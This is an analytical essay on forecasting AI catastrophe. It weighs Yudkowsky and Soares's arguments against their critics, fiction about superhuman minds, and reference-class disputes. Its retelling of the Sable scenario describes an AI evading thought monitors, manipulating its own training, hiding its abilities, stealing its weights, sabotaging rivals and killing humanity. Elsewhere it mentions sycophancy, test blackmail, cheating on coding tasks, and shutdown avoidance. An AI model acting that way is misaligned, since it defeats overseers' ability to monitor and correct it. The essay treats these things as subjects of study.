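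The disagreement about whether training gives a system the intended goal matters more than any disagreement about skill. Both sides can accept the lesson of Deep Blue, that a very capable system tends to get what it aims at. Greater skill therefore makes a good outcome more likely if the system has the intended goal and a bad outcome more likely if it doesn't.

In a point-by-point reply to the Mechanize essay, S.K. cites GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that flattered users even though OpenAI's guidelines prohibited it. This is good evidence that training can reward behavior its designers did not intend. It is weaker evidence that the designers would fail to notice, since people did notice the flattery.

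A superintelligence would by definition have a large advantage in skill over any one person, but perhaps not over governments, companies or people using other AI systems. It also may not be competing with anyone, since a system that cures a disease, unlike a chess player, can succeed without anyone losing. "Winning" could mean anything from owning more than people do to killing everyone, so a forecast that the AI will win is not informative until the forecaster says which meaning is intended.

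The last condition, that the domain contains every option that matters, clearly fails. Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or say precisely what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a beginner on the board but easy to contain in the wider world, because the beginner knows it won't reach out and knock over the pieces.

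A perfect tic-tac-toe program can't beat a competent person by playing tic-tac-toe, but a more capable system might act outside the game. In Yudkowsky's example, it might use its own circuits as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face.

In stronger cases, we wouldn't recognize a winning strategy even if we saw it. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house could understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but if they were shown a drawing of an air conditioner, they would lack the facts needed to see why it works.

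A superintelligence might use strategies nobody has imagined, which is a good reason to distrust any list of things it could not do. But physical limits and chance would still apply to those strategies, so we should not assume that it could do anything. An eleventh-century forecaster who expected people to overcome every obstacle would have been right that they would learn to cool hot houses, but wrong about much else.

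### Inferring a step when the goal is unknown

If we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently between its parts, even if we had no idea what the machine was for. Arbital uses this example to introduce instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would take some of the same steps. A system trying to prove theorems and a system trying to cure cancer would both do better with more computing power, and neither could finish if someone switched it off. We may therefore be surer that a capable system would seek resources and avoid shutdown than we are about its final goal.

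This partly makes up for not knowing the goal, and it is the main reason Yudkowsky and Soares can predict disaster while calling an AI's preferences unpredictable. But the inference is strongest for goals with no natural end. A thermostat doesn't need a second boiler once the room is warm, and a system whose only goal is to answer one question may need very little. Seizing resources can also be a worse option than buying or asking for them, especially while others can retaliate.

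"Nearly any goal" also refers to all the goals someone could imagine, but training does not pick from these at random. Developers try to select for systems that do as people ask and stop when told to. How well they can do this with gradient descent is, again, disputed.

### Easy and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between hard calls and easy calls in their book. Quirk's review, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, praises this passage and quotes its example of a lottery ticket. Nobody knows which numbers you will choose or which will come up, but because of that uncertainty, we can predict very confidently that you won't win.

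A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible combinations, and only one wins, so someone who knows nothing about the draw can still predict that a given ticket will almost certainly lose. Similarly, it is hard to predict the exact form of a superintelligence or how it would defeat people, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it is easy to predict that people would lose if anyone builds it with methods like today's.

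We can predict that a lottery ticket will probably lose because nobody controls the draw and nearly all possible draws make it lose, while we can predict the likely winner of the chess game because one player is very good at steering it toward a win. The case for disaster needs both kinds of reasoning. Training has to produce a system with one of the many goals that leave no room for human survival, as in the lottery, and the system then has to be able to achieve that goal, as in chess. A reader who assigns a probability of 90 percent to the first step, and 90 percent to the second if the first happens, should assign 81 percent to disaster. If both figures are 60 percent, the probability of disaster is 36 percent.

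The lottery half of the argument is weaker. A lottery machine gives every combination the same chance, but nobody knows how likely training is to produce each possible goal. Barnett and colleagues compare the argument to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. One could list many possible motives, including a plot to poison everyone, but a long list is no reason for suspicion.

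They are right that counting possible motives is not enough. But we trust a coworker not to poison us because we have long experience with people who could have and didn't. We also have extensive experience with AI systems, though none with systems that could have taken over if they had tried.

### Whether such forecasts can be tested

Barnett and colleagues' main charge is that the theory behind the book can't be tested. They ask for falsifiable predictions about weaker systems, not an actual hostile superintelligence, and say that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no such predictions. They add that the two did not foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make such capable models act friendly, and have since maintained that their views were compatible with the new evidence. Barnett and colleagues consider this closer to theology than to science.

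They also argue that the evidence contradicts the theory. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, see it plotting to kill everyone. The book's online appendix lists bad behavior such as blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks, but Barnett and colleagues regard all of it as human behavior rather than the product of alien drives. This appeal to evidence is hard to reconcile with the charge that the theory is untestable, because evidence can't count against a theory that predicts nothing. A better version of their complaint is that the theory is too vague for anyone to say how much the evidence should count.

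S.K. replies that no current model could survive independently or take over, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying. If so, both sides should expect good behavior now, and seeing it proves little. Suppose a present-day system has a 95 percent chance of behaving well in some test if the pessimists are right, and a 99 percent chance if the optimists are right. Someone who starts out evenly divided and sees the system behave well should lower their probability that the pessimists are right only from 50 to 49 percent. If the system behaves badly, they should raise it to 83 percent.

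Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore treat friendly behavior as weak evidence and blackmail as strong evidence without contradicting themselves. But weak evidence adds up, and after twenty independent tests with good results, the probability of the pessimists' theory should fall to about 30 percent. A million conversations with one model amount to far fewer than a million independent tests, so the effect is hard to calculate. Still, pessimists should have become at least somewhat less confident as friendly models accumulated, unless other evidence offset this.

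Whether an AI's bad behavior is humanlike or alien may matter less than either side suggests. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay notes that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be dangerous. Whether training produces the motives developers intended matters more to a forecaster.

Other commenters there defend reasoning without experiments. They argue that if a danger follows logically from what a future system would be able to do, its absence from current systems doesn't refute it. This is partly right, since engineers can calculate that a bridge would fall before anyone builds it. But their calculation uses laws that others have tested on existing bridges. The argument about AI uses premises about what training does, and researchers can test at least some of those on existing systems.

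Critics also object that someone who knows where a process will end should normally be able to predict something about the middle. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also predict where telescopes will find it next month. A climate forecast for 2100 implies something about 2040, even though no one can forecast a particular day's weather that far ahead.

We can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, we can't say in which minute it will decay, but we can be practically certain that it will decay within an hour. A beginner can likewise be sure of losing to a chess program without knowing how the board will look after twenty moves. Even in these cases, we can make some earlier predictions. About half of a large sample of such atoms will decay in the first minute, and the chess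 program will already have beaten many other people. We are confident of the outcome because people have tested the theory in similar cases.

So a theory of AI should still yield some early predictions, although the exceptions mean it need not predict dates and methods. Some plausible predictions follow from the argument itself. As systems become more capable, they should more often reach their goals by routes their developers did not foresee, and more often seek extra access or computing power when it would help with a task. If developers' methods are as crude as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the gap between intended and actual motives should persist in better models rather than shrink steadily. If these predictions failed repeatedly, the case for disaster would be much weaker.

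Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill everyone, and that their methods have to work on the first try once it is. In the discussion around *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a critic of their book objects that this argument assumes we can't learn about future systems from present techniques. The critic thinks the argument could show that those techniques might fail, but not that they necessarily will.

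Barnett and colleagues deny that there is a sharp line between AI systems that people can control and ones that could take over the world. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful to switch off easily but too weak to take over, and they expect AI systems to spend time in the same middle range, where developers can find and fix problems. Yudkowsky and Soares answer a similar objection by comparing AI systems to captive dragons, which would roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they matured. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows anything about how dragons mature, whereas OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company found and corrected faults.

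A gradual increase in capability through that middle range would give both sides much better evidence. It would have to include systems that could sometimes resist correction, because current models provide the least information about those cases. S.K. adds that capable systems may recognize tests and have no reason to resist until they could succeed, in which case even a slow increase might be falsely reassuring. Barnett and colleagues' forecast that developers will keep finding and fixing the problems would be just as hard to check in advance.

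## How fiction depicts minds smarter than their authors

In the 1960s, Vernor Vinge sent the magazine editor John W. Campbell a story about a person with amplified intelligence. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge had written about an amplified chimpanzee in "Bookworm, Run!", which appeared in Campbell's magazine *Analog* in 1966, but he never wrote the sequel he thought important, about the first amplified human.

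Arbital's *Vinge's Law* reproduces Vinge's advice that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children, as Wilmar Shiras did in *Children of the Atom*, or in disguise, as Campbell did in his own story "The Idealists". Vinge added an option Campbell had not mentioned, a superhuman who has gone senile, which he had seen in an episode of the TV comedy *Quark*. In each case the author only has to write behavior an ordinary person could produce.

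Yudkowsky later shortened this to the law that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. This is Vinge's Principle applied to novels, but novelists, unlike forecasters, can get around the limit by arranging the story so that readers don't have to see the superhuman mind at work.

### A narrator who can't keep up

The first novel about superhuman intelligence was probably J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911). In a 2025 essay for Literary Hub, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang explains why nobody wrote one sooner. For centuries, Europeans had ranked angels above people on a fixed scale and did not expect anyone to move up it. After Darwin, many people imagined evolution as an upward line, although Darwin had described branches. Francis Galton and Alfred Binet then tried to measure intelligence. A novelist could now imagine someone further along the line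 who was more than human without being supernatural.

In Beresford's novel, a famous cricketer named Ginger Stott wants a son with no habits, so that he can train him perfectly, but the boy, Victor, turns out to be a superhuman genius with no interest in cricket. A wealthy neighbor, Henry Challis, lets Victor use his library freely. After one conversation with the child, Challis concludes in terror that people enjoy life only because there are things they don't know, and that perfect knowledge would be a kind of death. Beresford can write Challis's terror convincingly without knowing what Victor knows.

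Victor dies before he can do much. As Chiang points out, this spares Beresford from depicting what another character in the book calls "inconceivable", and later authors used the same solution. The superhumans in Edmond Hamilton's "The Man Who Evolved" and John Taine's *Seeds of Life* die or revert before they can carry out their plans to conquer humanity. In *Odd John* (1935), Olaf Stapledon kept his superhuman alive longer by making him practical. John learns to fight, makes money and finds others like himself, who have had little effect on the world because they prefer to hide. Together they set up a colony, but when the world's governments see it as a threat, the colonists choose to die rather than fight.

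### A lecture, then silence

In *Golem XIV* (1981), Stanisław Lem lets the superhuman mind do most of the talking. Golem, an American supercomputer, gives lectures instead of helping people win wars. It stopped helping because it considers war illogical, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in fiction*.

Lem surrounds the lectures with invented documents, including instructions for first-time visitors (reproduced on his official website, Lem.pl). According to the instructions, Golem has no personality or character that people could intuitively understand. It may act as if it has both, but only because this suits its intentions, which are largely unknown. Visitors have to settle the topic at least four weeks ahead, or eight if anyone is coming from outside the United States, and Golem knows who will be there.

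Golem criticizes human culture and people's flattering ideas about evolution, and describes how machine intelligence might develop far beyond Golem's own level. Golem then leaves the human world, and Lem doesn't explain why. Its companion machine, Honest Annie, doesn't talk to people.

In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, the supercomputer Golem has to lecture at a level people can follow, which gives Lem a plausible reason to write the lectures that way. Another computer, Honest Annie, is silent. Her silence could fit any degree of intelligence, because Lem doesn't have to write anything a smarter mind would say. But a broken machine would be just as silent, so readers have to trust that Annie is brilliant.

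In a comment on Lem.pl, Lem wrote that many of Golem's views on the accidental origin of humanity were his own, only "expressed with more emphasis and pathos". He did not share Golem's view that human emotion and the ethics of the Gospels are redundant, or agree with its advice that people give up being human. But he compared the book of lectures to a magnifying projector, and said that anyone who shrank the images to their original size would find Lem's opinions.

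Golem also argues that individual animals and people serve only to amplify the genetic code. Lem noted that he had published this idea three years before the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote about selfish genes. So one of the best ideas Lem gave to a superhuman machine was one that a well-read novelist could have.

### Intelligence from the inside

An author who tells a story from a superior mind's point of view has to portray its thoughts, which a story told by a baffled journalist can leave out. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Intelligence*, one solution is to start with an animal or a person of low intelligence, so that the higher intelligence is not hopelessly out of reach. Daniel Keyes did this in *Flowers for Algernon*, a 1959 story he expanded into a novel in 1966. Charlie Gordon, a man with an intellectual disability, keeps a diary before and after an experimental operation. At first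 the reader understands more than Charlie does. His spelling, vocabulary and grasp of other people then improve until he overtakes everyone around him. For most of that rise, Keyes was depicting levels of intelligence he knew well.

To show Charlie at his most intelligent, Keyes needed another method. Reactor's *The Rat Race* (2024) describes a scene in which Professor Nemur, who leads the project, explains the biology of Charlie's original disability to a group of scientists. Charlie asks about a new theory of enzymes that appeared days earlier in an Indian journal and contradicts much of what Nemur has said. None of the experts has read it, because nobody has translated it yet.

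In Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, an operation raises Charlie's intelligence, and he embarrasses experts by discussing a theory from a journal they haven't read. Keyes made up both the journal and the theory, but the scene works because readers see the experts embarrassed and infer that Charlie must be brilliant. His advantage is that he reads more, and in more languages, which extends an ordinary human ability. The effects of the operation soon wear off and Charlie loses the intelligence he gained, so Keyes never has to depict a more intelligent Charlie.

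In Ted Chiang's 1991 story "Understand", a man recovering from brain damage takes an experimental hormone, then steals more of it. He outwits the government agents who pursue him, designs a new language to hold his thoughts, and finally meets an equally enhanced rival with different aims, who destroys him. Chiang describes what the new language can do but never shows a sentence of it, and the man narrates the story in English. The rival also helps Chiang portray a superhuman mind, because readers can believe that two minds are evenly matched without being able to judge how good either one is.

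In Thomas Disch's *Camp Concentration* (1968), the narrator's prose becomes richer and more difficult as his intelligence rises. This technique is more demanding than describing brilliance, because Disch had to show the improvement on the page. It also has an obvious limit, since the narrator could never write better than Disch.

### A law of nature that keeps the greatest minds away

Vinge eventually found a way to write about superhuman minds that Campbell might have accepted. He told Blaschke in a 2003 interview that he liked stories about interstellar empires but had come to think such empires would belong to an age after humans. One way around this was a disaster big enough to set technology back, and another was to change the laws of physics.

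In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), a mind's abilities depend on where it is in the galaxy. In the Slow Zone, which includes Earth, nothing travels faster than light and no machine becomes smarter than people. Further out, in the Beyond, starships are faster and computers more capable. Godlike minds called Powers live at the galaxy's edge, in the Transcend. Human researchers there wake an ancient, hostile Power, and the survivors flee inward to a planet whose inhabitants have medieval technology. This lets Vinge tell most of the story through characters the reader understands, while news of the Power's actions arrives from a distance.

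Vinge called the zones "a very tunable restriction on progress". He invented them because he couldn't write the novel without them, so they aren't evidence that superhuman minds will stay far away from us. He thought people on Earth would probably build such minds fairly soon. He also told Blaschke that in other hard science fiction you can often see where the author has added something to keep the background intelligible.

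### Machines that rule well

The best-known benevolent superintelligences are the Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. They run the starships and vast artificial habitats of the Culture, whose people live in comfort without needing to work. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) calls these books the most sustained attempt in fiction to imagine a society governed by benevolent AI.

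Banks also often kept the Minds at a distance. His main characters are usually people, often agents the Culture sends to interfere in less advanced societies, and readers may learn what the Minds were planning only near the end. *Excession* (1996) is an exception, with many of the Minds' messages to one another. They joke, sulk and conspire, and come across as extremely clever and well-informed people.

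A society where nearly everyone is safe and content offers little plot. Banks therefore set most of his stories at the Culture's borders, where there were still wars to fight and governments to overthrow. A reader who judged the Culture only by these plots might think it much more violent than Banks intended.

### What an author can fake

Speed is the easiest aspect of superior intelligence for an author to fake. According to Arbital, the novelist Larry Niven observed that an author can spend months on a puzzle that a character then solves in seconds. This makes Vinge's "weak superhumanity", a human mind running faster, much easier to write than a mind that is qualitatively smarter.

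Yudkowsky lists three other tricks. An author can use earlier chapters to plant whatever the hero will need, whereas real people have to make do with what is around them. The author can also choose only problems that the character is able to solve, and can make a clever plan work, though in real life many plans that seem clever fail. Together these tricks can make a character seem smarter than the author, but Yudkowsky says they work only up to a point.

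Authors cannot give a character an idea they could not have had themselves. A novelist in 2010 could write that a machine had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, then a famous open problem in mathematics, but could not include the proof without making a mathematical discovery. Readers would learn that the novelist thought a machine might one day find a proof, but not how the proof would work.

Fiction about superhuman minds is better evidence of how people imagine intelligence than of intelligence itself. For example, the SF Encyclopedia notes that writers often make superintelligent characters cold and amoral, and suggests this may be sour grapes, because we dislike the thought of having only a minor place.

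Under Vinge's Law, a character can't be smarter than its author, but the author doesn't have to be human. *GPT-5 writing a singularity scenario*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a story about an AI takeover, written almost entirely by OpenAI's GPT-5. One commenter called it the best story on the subject so far, but that is one reader's taste, and good prose doesn't show that the machine in the story is any smarter than a human author could have made it. A superintelligent author could write a character as intelligent as itself, but human readers might not be able to tell the character's insights from nonsense.

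### Whether stories are evidence

When Yudkowsky brings up advanced AI, more than half the time the first response is a question about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he argues that such stories are a bad place to start, even for people who know they aren't true.

A forecaster can give three possibilities and a probability for each, but a novelist has to pick one, because readers wouldn't enjoy a story told in probabilities. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero enters an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus with 45 percent. The novelist also has to supply many other details that nobody could know.

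The most important part of his argument concerns where an idea comes from. He uses "a bit of evidence" to mean evidence that doubles the odds in favor of a claim. Suppose that a detailed future like the one in *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, starts with odds of 1 to 2^100, or about one in 10^30. After 98 bits of evidence, the odds are 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. Only seven more bits would raise them to 32 to 1, or 97 percent. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the idea worth discussing. Someone who starts by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped gathering that evidence, because a screenwriter chose the idea for reasons unrelated to whether it would happen.

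This is right about the details of the film, but people who mention *The Matrix* often mean only that machines might take control of people. That claim is far less specific, so it needs much less evidence to be worth considering.

Yudkowsky also thinks films can influence people who don't believe them. When he asks someone to suppose that we build a very smart AI, they may reply, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" They treat the film as if it had happened in another country and we might learn from it. He did the same when someone cited Vinge's character Tunç Blumenthal as a reason to think that linking brains to computers would not make people much more powerful. Yudkowsky objected that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realized that he was arguing about a fictional character's abilities.

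In the books described above, Victor Stott dies, Charlie Gordon's intelligence fades, and Golem goes away. Campbell's letter suggests that the books end this way because their authors had to get rid of the superhuman characters somehow. This explanation is simpler than the idea that superhuman minds tend to burn out or lose interest in us, which a reader might otherwise take from these endings.

### What makes a good plot

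Fiction also has biases that run through whole genres. Cave and Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) surveyed 300 works, some of them nonfiction, and grouped what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing our identity as humans |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
| Machines that satisfy our desires | People no longer needing one another |
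| Power over others | Machines turning against us |

Which side of each pair a story falls on depends on whether humans control the machines. Dihal argues that our hopes lead us to imagine machines with humanlike qualities, and that these qualities would also let them refuse what we ask. For example, a robot that could choose to be your friend could also choose to end the friendship.

The Royal Society report, which drew on workshops with more than 150 experts, gives several reasons why fictional machines look and act like people. We think of ourselves as the most intelligent animals, so we model other intelligent beings on ourselves. Authors often give machines jobs that people do. Film and television need bodies on screen, and audiences care more easily about a robot played by a human actor. A system that runs as thousands of copies in data centers is harder to portray because it has no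 body to film and no human actor to help audiences care about it.

Plots also need conflict, which a robot rebellion provides. Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which the robots rebel and destroy their masters, and many writers have told similar stories since. Čapek wrote decades before anyone built an electronic computer, so he can't have known how AI systems would behave. Such stories would be evidence that AI systems will rebel only if people would have been less likely to write them had rebellion been less likely, and people evidently write them whatever the facts are.

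Stories also vary between countries in ways that the technology doesn't explain, since the same AI model would presumably behave much the same in London and Tokyo. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the aggressive machines common in Western fiction with Japanese ones, which are more often friends or tools, like the robot cat Doraemon.

None of this makes a machine rebellion less likely. A forecast's resemblance to science fiction is a poor argument either for or against it. We also can't assume that films exaggerate the danger. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Screenwriters avoid that story because it would be dull, as would one in which AI slowly improves the processing of insurance claims. They write instead about long wars that human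 heroes might win.

Fictional rules can end up in serious documents. Kanta Dihal, in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, found it "slightly terrifying" that a 100-page US Navy report referred to Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which she describes as a storytelling device. The laws require robots to protect and obey people, and many of Asimov's plots depend on the laws causing behavior nobody intended.

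### Where fiction can help

Extrapolation can't predict something that has no trend yet. Someone extrapolating from telephone calls in 1980 could have predicted how many calls people would make in 2000, but not that they would compete for the approval of strangers online. Sarma and colleagues argue in their RAND report that fiction is useful here, pointing out that writers explored cyberspace, ubiquitous social media and the attention economy before these became real. They suggest that stories may be especially good for thinking about qualitative breaks from a trend.

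These are impressive successes, but a list of successes is weak evidence without the failures. If writers had described 10,000 future technologies and only 50 had appeared, we could still fill a page with correct predictions. The Royal Society report notes that fiction also inspires some of the people who develop technology, so some stories may have come true partly because engineers read them.

Fiction is therefore much better at suggesting possibilities than at showing which are likely, but this is still useful to planners. Sarma and colleagues observe that defense planners don't wait to agree on the probability of a crisis before preparing for it, and recommend treating AI forecasts the same way. A government might realize from a story about a stolen AI model that it has no plan for such a theft, and that discovery would be useful even if the thieves in the story were unrealistic.

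Fiction becomes a problem for planners when they treat a story's details as findings. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) uses "futurethink" to describe policymakers' use of fictional scenarios to predict what AI will do, with futurists filling in missing information. The details they supply can determine the result. In 2024 exercises, according to Sarma and colleagues, the policies that participants recommended varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

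### The Sable story

Yudkowsky, who had warned against reasoning from fiction, later wrote a story with Nate Soares about an AI called Sable. It forms the middle part of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and SuperSummary's guide to the book retells it in detail.

A company called Galvanic runs an AI called Sable overnight on 200,000 chips to work on hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann Hypothesis. Sable spends part of the night improving how it thinks, and its reasoning changes so much that monitors trained to spot dangerous thoughts in their old form no longer recognize them. Sable decides that it could accomplish more if it were free. It expects Galvanic to train it further on whatever thinking led to good results, so it repeats certain thoughts while solving problems, and the company unknowingly builds its plan into later versions. Sable proves a few modest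 theorems but leaves the Riemann Hypothesis alone to avoid attracting attention.

Galvanic then sells Sable to other companies. Copies of Sable coordinate, steal the file that contains the model and set up an independent version on 2,000 chips. Over the following months, Sable earns and steals money, befriends lonely people, sabotages rival AI projects and designs a virus that gives people cancer. A tenth of humanity is dead within six months of the outbreak, and robots take over the missing workers' jobs. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself. It becomes a superintelligence and converts the Earth into machinery, killing everyone.

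The story uses several of novelists' devices, and it conveys Sable's ability partly through speed. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's calculation that Sable has more than a trillion thoughts in its 16-hour run. If each were worth one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need 14,000 years to get through them.

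*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a story about an AI called Sable, which doesn't become superintelligent until near the end. Sable can't safely improve itself at first, because further training might change its goals. It therefore spends most of the story committing fraud, theft and sabotage, as human criminals and spies do. When it does become superintelligent, it builds fusion reactors, self-copying molecular machines and solar collectors around the sun, all of which human scientists had already thought of.

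Yudkowsky and Soares explain some of these choices on the book's website. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible version of events. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped almost straight to superintelligence. They think real events can move that abruptly, but that readers would have found it less plausible in a story. As an example of real events that would have made bad fiction, they mention xAI, whose chatbot Grok called itself Adolf Hitler around the time the company won a US Defense Department contract.

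This is an unusually open admission that what readers find believable differs from what Yudkowsky and Soares think is likely. The story's pace is therefore not good evidence even of how fast they expect things to happen.

### Why a detailed story is an unlikely one

The Sable story "isn't a prediction", according to its authors. The book's online *Resources for Part II* explains that each choice in a scenario may seem plausible, but a few choices are enough to make the whole path very unlikely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if all the earlier ones did, the chance of the whole path is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent.

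| Chance of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

Adding details to a story often makes it more convincing but never more probable. "An AI escapes from its developer" must be at least as likely as "an AI escapes by manipulating its own training during an overnight mathematics test", because the second is one way for the first to happen. Many readers will still find the second easier to believe because they can picture it.

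The same arithmetic applies to reassuring stories. If avoiding disaster required ten separate safety measures to work, and each had an 80 percent chance of working, the chance of avoiding disaster would also be only 11 percent.

Yudkowsky and Soares stand by the story's ending, which they consider easy to predict, like a person's loss to a chess program. They say many different paths lead to that ending, and they mention alternatives at several points in the story to show this. For example, Sable might steal its own file through corporate spies, through a software flaw or by hiding the data in an ordinary transfer.

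Having several ways to complete each step can make a plan much more likely to succeed. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with only one method, which works half the time. The chance of completing all ten is about 0.1 percent. If each step instead has three independent methods that each work half the time, a step fails only when all three do, which happens 12.5 percent of the time. The chance of completing all ten steps rises to 0.875^10, or about 26 percent.

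Adding escape routes makes escape more likely only if the routes can fail independently. If every route requires the developer's monitoring to fail, and the chance of that is 30 percent, then no number of routes can raise the total above 30 percent. The ending therefore depends mainly on what all the routes have in common: an AI with goals that conflict with human survival, people who don't notice in time, and a large enough advantage in ability.

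The story can't provide evidence for any of these, because its authors decided how each attempt would turn out. The virus gets out of a laboratory partly because a security monitor is distracted, some neighbors are playing the bagpipes on a dare, and a researcher mistakes his symptoms for stress. A novelist can make all of this happen on the same day. The evidence has to come from the argument in the rest of the book, and a reader who is more worried after the story than after the argument has reason to ask what the story added.

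Scott Alexander thinks skeptics also misuse chains of probabilities. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025), he describes an argument that adds up the time needed to build a smarter-than-human AI, for it to spread through the economy and for it to become more powerful than people, so that the danger seems a century away. He replies that it is hard to choose reasonable numbers that leave less than a 5 to 10 percent chance of the full disaster within a decade. He doesn't show the calculation, so this is a judgment. But the general point is sound, because a skeptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and forgetting that some of them could happen together or in another way.

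According to Sarma and colleagues, defenders of detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027* say that these scenarios force critics to name the step they find implausible. This is useful when every path to the ending depends on that step. If a critic shows only that Sable could not have stolen its file in one particular way, the authors can replace that scene and keep the same ending.

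## Which past cases are the right comparison

Forecasters who rely on history reach different conclusions depending on which past cases they choose. Hanson compares AI to the arrival of farming and industry and concludes that the economy could double in weeks, while Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to electricity and expect decades of gradual change.

### Reference class tennis

In January 2010, a contributor to the forum LessWrong writing as "taw" argued that readers should dismiss the singularity out of hand. Taw classed it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and said such beliefs had a success rate of zero. Hanson compared the singularity with past jumps in economic growth, which he had also described in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*.

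Yudkowsky called disputes over which past cases are the right comparison "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). To show how easy it is to propose a reference class, he offered one of his own, great changes in what does the designing. The two earlier cases were the origin of life and the point at which people began to design things alongside evolution. Anyone who had expected the world to carry on much as before would have been badly wrong both times.

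Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that their comparison was the right one, but that doesn't help anyone who has to choose beforehand. If a single AI outgrows everything else, the best comparison will seem to be the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, it will seem to be the start of farming, and if nothing happens, the apocalypse predicted in the Book of Daniel.

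Taw's zero also depends on who counts as a prophet. If the class includes people who expected steam power to remake society, some of its members were right. Prophecies of human extinction must all have failed so far, because a correct one would have left nobody to count it. Even an unbroken run of failures doesn't justify a probability of zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, gives the next prophecy a 1/(n + 2) chance of coming true after n failures and no successes, or about 1 percent after a hundred failures.

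Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for problems like homework. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but actually finished one day before. When asked about earlier essays, they said they had finished those one day before too. With records like that for many students, a forecaster can predict when the next essay will be finished without hearing the student's plans. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. Animal brains, farming and industry are not similar to one another in that way, so the method's success with homework is little reason to trust it here.

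Hanson replied in the comments that he had never claimed one projection settled the matter, and that he had spent more time than most on Yudkowsky's arguments. He thought the real issue was how well people had tested their concepts, and he asked for the track record of forecasts built on "intelligence" and "self-improving". That request is fair, but "growth mode" has no such record either, since nobody has used it to predict a transition before it happened.

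### What people mean by an outside view

By 2021, people were using "outside view" to mean much more than base rates. *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), by Daniel Kokotajlo, lists things he had heard people call an outside view, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to a survey of experts, adjusting an estimate for a suspected bias, and distrusting an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. One well-known model of AI timelines appears on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

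Kokotajlo complained that these other methods get credit for how well reference classes did in experiments. He had also heard someone say that forecasters must use the outside view because no one has ever seen human-level AI take off. He thought this was exactly backwards, since the method works best when there are many past cases.

He reserved "reference class" for a large set of closely similar cases and called anything looser an analogy. By that standard, electrification is an analogy based on one case, and Hanson's growth transitions are an analogy based on two or three. Roodman's curve is a trend extrapolation. Only taw's failed prophecies are numerous enough to be a reference class, and most of them have little in common with an engineering project.

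One reviewer objected that people misuse many good words, and said that contrasting inside and outside views had often improved his own judgment. Another reader still used the terms to distinguish reasoning based on patterns from reasoning based on mechanisms. The terms seem worth keeping for that purpose, as long as nobody treats either label as evidence that a forecast is reliable.

### One question answered from three precedents

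Suppose we want to know how long world output will take to double once human-level AI is widely used. Output growing at 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years.

If AI belongs with the failed prophecies, little changes and world output still doubles in 23 years. This comparison fits the question poorly, because failed prophecies are mainly a reason to doubt that human-level AI will arrive, and the question assumes that it has. Electrification gives no ready figure for world output, but if we suppose that AI adds a full percentage point to growth, output doubles in about 18 years. Hanson's round numbers for growth transitions give a doubling time of 3 to 12 weeks, and we can use the slower figure of 12 weeks.

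One way out of the tennis match is to use all three. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommended this in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013). A visitor choosing a restaurant in San Francisco can combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general liking for Asian food, giving more weight to whichever is the better guide. Here are two forecasters who do the same for AI:

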